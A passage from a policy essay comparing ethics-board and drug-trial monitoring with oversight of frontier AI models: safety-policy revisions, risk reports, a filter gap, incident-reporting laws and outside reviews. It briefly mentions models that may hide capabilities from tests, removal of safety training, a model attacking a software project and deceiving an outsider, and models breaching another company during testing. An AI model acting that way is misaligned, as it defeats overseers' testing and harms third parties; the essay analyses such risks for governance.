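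Premise 1 is therefore too strong. As long as its restrictions hold, a board can protect people from outcomes it has never considered. It is much harder for the board to judge, before training, when it will be safe to lift them.

### Where the safeguards fail

A conditional commitment does nothing if it covers the wrong capability. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, but the *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company's scaling policy did not require this. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A company that did only what the policy required could have released the model to everyone. An ordinary reviewer might have spotted the gap, since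 other companies' policies already covered cyberattacks.

Testers also have to be able to measure the condition. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos Preview could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and applied its safeguards for that danger anyway. This is a sensible response to an unclear result, although a developer that always did this would restrict some harmless models.

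The wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons caused a different problem. On a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many older models had already crossed it, because they make weapons experts generally more productive. Anthropic replied that this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, but a threshold gives outsiders little protection if the company that wrote it can reinterpret it after seeing the results. The model had also reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and its staff's impressions.

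People may also stop taking a condition seriously by the time a model meets it, because a sign that seems alarming six years ahead can easily seem normal if it arrives gradually. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, or come close, without a general pause. This is weaker evidence than a broken promise would be, because nobody made the commitment and "what looks like" deception is vague.

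Conditional commitments work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, as the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. Sycophancy is an example, since no single flattering answer would trigger a commitment.

Other dangers begin as soon as the model exists. A thief can take the weights before the final tests, and conditions on release don't prevent this, so security has to be in place before training starts. A developer that learns of the danger later can delete its own copy, but this works only if no one else has one.

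### The case for refusing some systems before development

If some checks always come too late, a board or government could forbid developers to build certain systems. David Janků argues for this in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. He thinks that tests before release are necessary but not sufficient, because some dangerous capabilities appear only in use and a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Someone can also retrain a model after it has passed, and removing its safety training can cost as little as $200.

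Janků's remaining reason is that a developer that finds its new model dangerous and decides not to release it still has a model that someone could steal or release by accident. Some developers might even build a dangerous model deliberately to study it, much as virologists alter viruses. Janků wants policymakers to define which systems are too risky to develop, possibly including agents that plan over long periods, and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

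Most of these reasons support closer checks after training, or a slow release, at least as well as they support refusal. The argument about theft is the exception, because the weights already exist and could be stolen before any later check. But a board can act on that argument only if it can recognise a dangerous system from the plan, and premise 2 is that it often can't. Refusing a whole type of system requires no forecast, but it does require a good definition of the type. Some of the Claude runs in Anthropic's security incidents involved more than a day of active work. If that counts as long-term planning, the rule might cover most frontier models.

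A board could instead base its refusal on something it can inspect, such as the developer's security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve weight security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. No incident had prompted it. A board could similarly forbid a training run until the developer's security had passed an outside inspection, and would need to predict only that the model would be worth stealing.

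Anderljung and colleagues argued more broadly in 2023 for standards that cover a model's whole life. They reasoned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation. Under their proposals, a developer would use small experiments to predict a model's capabilities before training it, and might have to meet safety conditions before training could start. The developer would then test the model during and after training, let outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it after release.

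The test results would determine how the developer could release the model. If they were inconclusive, the developer might release the model with some restrictions and watch it closely for about 12 months. If the risk was severe and no safeguard was good enough, the developer would keep the model secure and consider deleting it. Governments might also require a licence to release a model, and potentially to develop one. The United States already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and requires most people who keep certain dangerous germs to register.

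Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that there was no rigorous way to tell reliably from a plan whether a model would be dangerous. This matters less in their scheme than in Janků's, because a developer that met the standards could normally begin, and later checks could correct a bad forecast. They also cited a survey of 51 experts that shows support for risk assessments but not whether the assessments would be accurate. In it, 94% agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before release.

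### Replies to the case for refusal

One reply is that refusal based on imagined catastrophes has no natural limit, as Carpenter and Ezell warned about regulators. Anderljung and colleagues worry about a slower version, "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually count more capabilities as dangerous. Legislators could require officials to consider the scale and probability of each harm, but the researchers expect those estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious. A board that could make such estimates well would have less need to refuse plans as a precaution.

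Refusal also gives up benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the gains he expects in medicine and science and the danger of authoritarian states building AI first. He adds that AI will be among the best defences against other AI. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he runs a company that sells AI, but the companies that used Mythos Preview to repair their software are an example of the defensive benefit.

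Amodei wants developers to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. A board that takes this approach only delays the benefits, so lost benefits are a much weaker objection to it than to a permanent refusal. But a long delay could still lead to deaths if the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner.

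A third reply is that the work may move elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying a country's rules to every model that people there can use, wherever it was built, since companies would not want to lose those customers. This could address harms to users, but it would do little about a model that someone steals from a foreign laboratory or one that breaks into other companies during a test abroad. Refusal before development makes most sense for those dangers.

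Work can also shift to competitors without any company moving. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. This argument suits a company that wants to keep building, but it may still be correct. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a board that refused one company's plan might delay a dangerous capability by only a few months unless the company's competitors faced the same rule. The refusal could still be worthwhile if that company had poor security and its competitors did not.

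## How continuing review has worked in research on people

Premise 4 is that repeated review would detect harms in time to act. US regulations have required ethics boards to re-examine approved studies since the 1970s, so there is a long record for testing this premise.

### Which studies still get a yearly review

US review boards must re-examine riskier studies at least once a year, but the 2018 revision of the Common Rule dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk studies. *Final rule enhances protections for research participants, modernizes oversight system*, a government announcement reposted by Valdosta State University, justifies the change by saying that such review "does little to protect subjects".

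In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a US advisory body, also argued that yearly review of minimal-risk studies would add work and distract boards from riskier research (quoted in Institute of Medicine, *Responsible Research*, 2003). The commission wanted boards to focus on studies with high or unknown risks, because the first few trials of a new treatment can change what people know about its dangers.

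According to HHS, researchers whose studies no longer need continuing review don't have to confirm each year that the work is ongoing, but they must still report unanticipated problems and proposed changes to the study. The FDA kept its own continuing review requirement (Morgan Lewis, 2019). It has since proposed a narrower exemption, which Hurley describes in *FDA Proposes New Rules to Harmonize with Common Rule* as covering studies with only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left.

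The change matters for AI because SACHRP expected most AI studies that reach a board to count as minimal risk. Under the revised rule, those studies would get no continuing review unless a board asked for it. The commission's reasoning would support continuing review by default for a frontier model, because its risks are unknown at the start.

### The Inspector General's inquiry

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) gives the most detailed account of what boards do in a continuing review. The investigators spoke with representatives of about 75 boards, sat in on meetings, accompanied FDA inspectors and visited the boards of six academic health centres. They did not audit boards or investigate particular cases. The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, so the findings probably describe busy boards better than less busy ones.

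The investigators concluded that reviews of continuing research were often "hurried and superficial". A typical meeting at the six centres lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 new studies, nine expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events. That left an average of less than two minutes for each of the 91 items. At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes, relying on what staff and a single reviewer had already read. Some members considered annual reviews a job for the staff and barely looked at the reports beforehand.

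Boards were also receiving more reports of adverse events than they could use. One got about 200 a month. Companies sent in anything that might later expose them to a lawsuit. They seldom said how many patients were in the whole trial, so a board that read about five cases of liver damage could not tell whether they had occurred among 50 patients or 5,000. One official found that members had reviewed 53 reports at the last two meetings without changing anything.

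The investigators named six causes:

- Boards had too much work. New studies at the centres they visited had increased by an average of 42% in five years, and members were under pressure to spend their time treating paying patients.
- Data and safety monitoring boards and audit teams examined many large trials closely, but rarely told the ethics boards what they had found.
- The FDA did not routinely tell boards when it had acted against one of their researchers.
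- Boards often lacked the scientific expertise to assess results.
- Boards had few members from outside science and the institution.
- Boards trusted researchers and did not want to police them. One member said, "we are not watchdogs."

More money would help with the workload and could pay for experts. It would do little about the second and third causes, where somebody had the information and didn't pass it on. The last cause, reliance on trust, is partly a choice. Trust makes researchers more willing to cooperate, but a board that relies on it learns mostly what researchers decide to report.

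In an earlier inquiry into trials of medical devices, the same office found reason for concern at 11 of 20 sites. In one case, researchers implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. Another project continued for six weeks after the board suspended it. A yearly form would probably not have revealed either problem, because researchers filled it in themselves and boards rarely visited to check.

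The Inspector General's office did not claim that abuse was widespread. Its evidence shows that boards were poorly placed to notice new dangers, but not how many they missed.

### Other countries and later evidence

The problem existed before 1998 and outside the United States. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1975 study of 61 institutions in which half the boards seldom or never reviewed researchers' interim reports. In Canada, the National Council on Bioethics in Human Research published a study of 68 boards in 1995, though many boards did not answer every question. Of the 45 that answered about annual reports, 24 (53%) required them. Only 8 of 44 (18%) did ongoing review or audit, and 2 of 29 (7%) periodically checked patients' charts.

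More recently, Shereen Cox and two colleagues at the University of Oslo interviewed representatives of research ethics committees in 19 European countries. After approving a trial, most committees did little except consider amendments to the protocol. The majority had no compulsory continuing review and did not receive notices of adverse events or protocol violations, which the national drug regulator usually handled. The representatives said their committees lacked the legal backing, staff and time to do more. Some did not think it was their job. With at most a few interviewees per country, the study is better evidence of how committees see their role than of how common each practice is.

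Some American universities also send staff to check on approved studies. *Institutional Review Boards and post-approval monitoring (PAM) of human research* (2023) examined the websites of 235 university boards and found that 54 described such monitoring. The true number may be higher, since a university can run a programme without mentioning it online. Monitors read consent forms and patient records, interview the research team and sometimes watch the research. They have found missing consent forms, unapproved changes and serious adverse events that researchers had failed to report.

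Such visits can be cheap. In a Scottish programme described in 1997, two committee members followed up about a tenth of 311 projects by questioning the researchers and inspecting records. Each check took about six hours of work in total and cost £120.

These visits address the Inspector General's complaint that boards saw only paperwork. But monitors mainly check whether researchers are following the approved plan, and a frontier model can cause harm even when its developer follows the plan exactly. An inspector who visited AISI during its July 2026 cyber test would have found the internet access on and the filters off, as AISI intended, and could have objected only by questioning the plan itself.

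Nobody has shown that American boards now protect people better than they did in 1998. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, reports that the two federal agencies overseeing the country's roughly 2,300 boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people, which is difficult partly because no validated measure exists. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, an average board would be inspected about once every 17 years, and the inspectors would check only whether it had followed the regulations.

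### Data and safety monitoring boards

The data and safety monitoring boards that oversee some clinical trials also review research repeatedly, but they advise the sponsor, usually the company or public body responsible for the trial. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, these boards have existed since the early 1960s and are now common even in some fairly small trials.

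In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the real drug, and the monitoring board is often the only group that can see the accumulating results for each treatment. Reviewers need those results because many harms can't be identified from a single case. Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is so rare that one case can suggest the drug caused it. But some 70-year-olds would have a heart attack without the drug, so reviewers have to compare the number of heart attacks among people taking it with the number among people who are not.

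In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In 1989, the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two of these drugs because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. An ethics board that received the 78 deaths as separate reports would have seen only that heart patients were dying, as some were expected to.

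The sponsor sets up the monitoring board, but the FDA says the board should be independent of the sponsor and have no part in running the trial. A company with millions of dollars at stake might otherwise explain away a bad result. Keeping interim results secret also protects the trial, because doctors who knew one treatment was ahead might stop enrolling patients or start treating them differently.

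Monitoring boards have limits too. US drug regulations require one only for certain emergency research in which patients can't give consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one when subjects are at risk of death or serious illness. The board's recommendations go to the sponsor, who can reject them. A board may also be useless in a short trial, which can finish before the board meets unless the trial is paused. And as the Inspector General found, the ethics board, which can withdraw approval, might never hear what the monitoring board had learned.

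### Why monitoring boards fix their boundaries in advance

Each time a board checks a trial's results, it has another chance to mistake a chance difference for a real effect. Suppose a trial compares a useless drug with a placebo. The two groups will still differ a little by chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A board that checks once, at the end, therefore has a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the drug has an effect. If it checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%.

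If each look used new patients, the figure would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The actual figure is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The correlation between the test results at looks *j* and *k*, where *j* is the earlier one, is √(*j*/*k*). For the first two looks, that is about 0.71.

More looks at the data raise the false-alarm rate further. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's finding that ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

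In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different remedy, which makes it very hard to stop early and gradually easier later. Let *z* be the measured difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. At look *k* of *K*, the board stops only if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least

*z*_k = *C* × √(*K*/*k*)

For five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, *C* is about 2.04. A single test at the 5% level would use 1.96.

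| Look | Share of data collected | Chance of a false alarm so far, using 5% at every look | O'Brien-Fleming boundary for *z* | Equivalent significance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 11% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 13% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A board using these boundaries would stop the trial at the first look only if the result were overwhelming. At the last look, the threshold is almost the usual 5%, so checking the data four times along the way reduces the trial's chance of detecting a real effect very little.

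The calculation works only if the board keeps to its plan. McPherson stressed that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks. A board that adds a look because the results seem interesting has a higher false-alarm rate than it thinks. The same problem could arise in AI testing if a developer reran a noisy safety test after each small change to a model and released the first version that happened to pass.

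A strict boundary can also keep a trial going when the drug appears to be causing harm. At the second look, patients on the drug might have had so many more heart attacks that chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1% of the time. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the trial would continue. Trials can set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, accepting more false alarms because missing a real danger is worse. Monitoring boards also use their judgement, since no formula can determine how many extra headaches are worth one fewer stroke.

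### The cost of stopping early

The case for stopping a trial early is strong when one treatment is clearly better. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that patients may otherwise receive a treatment that researchers could already have known to be inferior. But trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because a trial is more likely to reach the threshold for stopping when chance has inflated its results.

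Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and a trial is large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting this by the end. The standard error would be about 1.8 points at the end, but about 2.8 at the second look, with only 40% of the data. To cross the boundary of 3.23 standard errors at that look, the measured benefit would have to be at least 9.1 points, nearly twice the true figure. Roughly 7% of such trials would cross it, and the measured benefit would be too high in all of them. The minimum is still 6.1 points at the third look. By the fourth it is 4.6, so stopping no longer requires an exaggerated result.

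Stopping early also leaves researchers with less information about side effects, particularly rare or slow ones. A board that stops a trial because the drug seems to work may overestimate its benefits and know too little about its dangers. When a board stops a trial for harm, the measured harm will probably be too large, but this mistake is usually less serious.

### Studies that companies promise to do after approval

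Drug regulators often approve a drug before every question about it is answered, on the understanding that the company will do more studies later. This resembles releasing an AI model and continuing to investigate its risks, so how often drug companies finish those studies is relevant here.

Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, followed the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By January 2013, companies had still not fulfilled 50 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (59%), according to *Delays between post marketing studies and FDA approvals*. Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013) reports that drugs given a faster review had been tested in fewer patients and still had unanswered safety questions, so they most needed later evidence.

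Newer figures look much better. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reports on research by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues, who examined 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. By the end of 2023, companies had completed 76 (86%) of the 88 trials that they had promised or the FDA had required at approval. Researchers had published the results of 67 of those, but safety results appeared less often than results on whether the drug worked (75% against 94%).

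Some of the improvement is probably real, but the two studies counted different things. Siebert and colleagues looked only at trials of safety or efficacy, while Moore and Furberg counted study commitments more generally. Among drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, only 33 of 331 commitments were for new clinical trials. The high completion rate in the newer study therefore doesn't show that companies now fulfil most of their commitments.

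Even a completed study may come too late for people who have already taken the drug. Companies have a much stronger reason to finish a study while they are waiting for permission to sell the drug. Once they have permission, they lose little by delaying unless the regulator is willing to penalize them or withdraw the drug.

### What makes repeated review more than paperwork

Annual reviews by ethics boards are often a formality, while monitoring boards can stop a dangerous trial. Both look at a study more than once, and the most important difference is probably the information they receive. A monitoring board sees new results, with the total number of patients and a comparison group, while an ethics board often sees the original plan again and reports of separate incidents. Giving the ethics board more time would help only if it also got better information.

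The reviewers also need to understand the results well enough to challenge a researcher's explanation, and they need some distance from the researchers, because otherwise they may not want to challenge it. Monitoring boards include experts in the disease and in statistics, while many ethics boards told the Inspector General that they lacked such people.

A boundary fixed in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result, as Anthropic did when it decided that its threshold for novel weapons should not be read literally. But a boundary has no effect unless somebody acts when a result crosses it. Monitoring boards can only make recommendations, so they depend on the sponsor to act on them. The ethics board can end its approval, so the simplest way to fix the system that the Inspector General described would have been to send the monitoring board's findings to the ethics board.

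Premise 4 is therefore false of much of the continuing review that boards have done, but more plausible for review designed like a monitoring board's. That design is harder to use for AI than for drug trials. A monitoring board knows who is taking the drug and which outcomes to count, and it has a comparison group of similar people who are not taking it. The developer of a model used by hundreds of millions of people may have no such group, and it will not be counting harms that nobody has thought of.

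## Periodic reports and incident reporting for frontier models

No ethics board re-examines frontier models each year, but two recent practices do a similar job. Some AI developers publish regular reports on the risks of their models, and governments have begun to require developers to reassess models and report serious incidents. Ethics boards often learned little from continuing review because researchers sent them paperwork instead of results, and these AI practices may have the same weakness.

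### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example because the company has rewritten it several times and given its reasons. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

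Anthropic also had to test its models regularly, at first every three months. In October 2024 it reported that it had not fully followed some of its rules. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses: the latest tests were three days late, some left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and testers in one domain had not designed their tests to establish the required safety margin. The company thought the lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed testing.

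Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer implies that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also turns some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. In their place, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. GovAI describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a future model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model would then need, which is close to premise 2.

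Two weeks before it changed the policy, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite, and it published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 anyway, but the change removed a duty that it might soon have had to meet.

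GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the new policy. They thought the pause commitment had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But the old commitment was never as firm as many people believed. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version of the policy extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The researchers eventually decided that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep.

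Harsher criticism came in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause.

The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to build an internal method that could defeat its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. It finished in October, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so this is stronger evidence that it works on its goals than that the filters are good.

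Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July:

- Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that the company could still pause if it chose to.
- Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees who choose some of the company's directors. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.
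- Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- Version 3.4 changed the automated research threshold again, let reports describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

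The third of these revisions followed the dispute over whether Mythos Preview and older models had already crossed the weapons threshold as literally worded. It changed the threshold from a model that could "significantly help" a capable group to one that can replace the scarce experts such a group would need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic now says its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold.

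The new wording may well describe the danger better. But a threshold that a company can move after a model reaches it is a much weaker boundary than a clinical trial's. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He would prefer that they honour thresholds even when the result seems silly, and require much stronger reasons to change one that a model is about to cross.

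### What a risk report covers

A risk report covers every model that Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, its test results and its safeguards, then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also review its decisions to start using new models internally since the last report, and say whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what it has learned. An ethics board that receives the original protocol again each year has much less information to judge from.

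Because of the 30-day allowance, outsiders could wait about seven months to learn that Anthropic had altered a safeguard, if it made the change the day after a report's cut-off and published the next report six months after that one.

Two rules shorten the wait for analyses of new models. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. The rules also don't require analysis of cyberattacks, which are not among the policy's main categories of risk.

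Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition.

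### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second in the series, came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. It described a safeguard failure that the first report had missed completely.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models helping anyone make a biological weapon, but that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors write and rate answers for training. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but often not thoroughly enough to stop a would-be attacker from getting hired. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have shown they were off.

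Anthropic then used Claude to search every message people had sent in those months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, but says the discovery makes other undetected problems seem more likely.

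The company also retroactively changed its February assessment of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". This is the best example so far of a later review correcting an earlier one. The February report missed the gap because its writers had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and more frequent reports would not have helped until someone did. It is unclear whether preparing the August report helped anyone find the gap, or whether staff found it some other way and the report only made it public.

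### What the law requires

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but developers also have legal duties in Europe and California, and will soon have them in New York.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Developers that sign the code must test models at trigger points they define in advance and update a model's risk report if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates an office to oversee large developers.

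| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In use. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying Act since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Regular reassessment | An updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed | A summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A yearly review of the developer's safety framework |
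| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

Most of these deadlines are at least as strict as the one or two weeks that OHRP recommends for research on people. But they apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident, and California's is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

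Claude Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outsider instead of its developer. The missing contractor filters would probably not qualify either. The EU's five-day category looks more likely to cover an event like the OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face.

Like OHRP's deadlines, these begin only once the developer knows about the incident, so they would have done little to shorten the two-month delay over the false police tip. If the contractor gap had counted as an incident in California, the 15 days allowed for reporting it would have been only about 4% of the total delay, and the other 96% was the time Anthropic took to notice the gap.

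### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Many AI rules apply to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. A government would identify the large developers, for example by how much they spend on AI research, and set requirements for how each manages risk across all its work.

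One argument for regulating companies instead of individual models is that compute has become a poor guide to danger, so a compute threshold may catch a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does, not from the properties of a single model. Poor security can expose all of a company's models to theft, and a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Governments already supervise large financial firms as whole institutions instead of approving each transaction.

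Regulating developers rather than individual models suits a product that keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in a year, and a regulator that approved models one at a time would have had to decide whether each update was a new model. A regulator that oversaw developers could ask how OpenAI tests any update and who can block one. The contractor gap is an even better example because it affected many models for eleven months and was not a feature of any of them. A board reviewing a protocol for a new model would have had no particular reason to ask about the software settings on a contractor platform.

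Under this approach, a small company could build a dangerous model without spending enough to be regulated. A government could keep some rules about models for such cases. A developer with good general procedures might also mishandle an unusual model, so models still need to be tested even when the company is regulated.

### Whether the reviews come often enough

AI models may need more frequent review than drug trials, where a year between reviews may be reasonable, because models change while a drug stays the same. They may also now be improving faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If so, six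 months between reports now allows for about a year of progress at the old rate, with a range of about 8 to 18 months.

Anthropic could halve the interval, but its experience in 2024 suggests the tests might get worse. It could also tie reviews to measured progress instead of the calendar. The second version of its policy partly did this by requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms.

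Outside reviews take longer still. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The delay made this finding much less useful as an early warning.

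In November, Cotra (2026) reported in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential evidence. The disagreement matters because crossing this threshold makes a model "highly capable", which can make outside review compulsory.

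### What reviewers can see

Monitoring boards in clinical trials are useful largely because they see the results themselves. AI reviewers have had very different levels of access.

Anthropic gave METR some non-public material for its review of the February report. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support the report's verdict of very low risk. The section relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the verdict because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. An ethics board skimming a yearly form would be unlikely to notice a bad argument for a conclusion that was probably right.

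By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could check the report's reasoning but not whether the company had left anything out.

METR got much more evidence for its October investigation of research speed, but the public did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

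Secrecy was less of a problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk of AI agents going rogue inside their companies during the same four weeks. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Assessing the companies at the same time makes it harder for any of them to choose a flattering moment.

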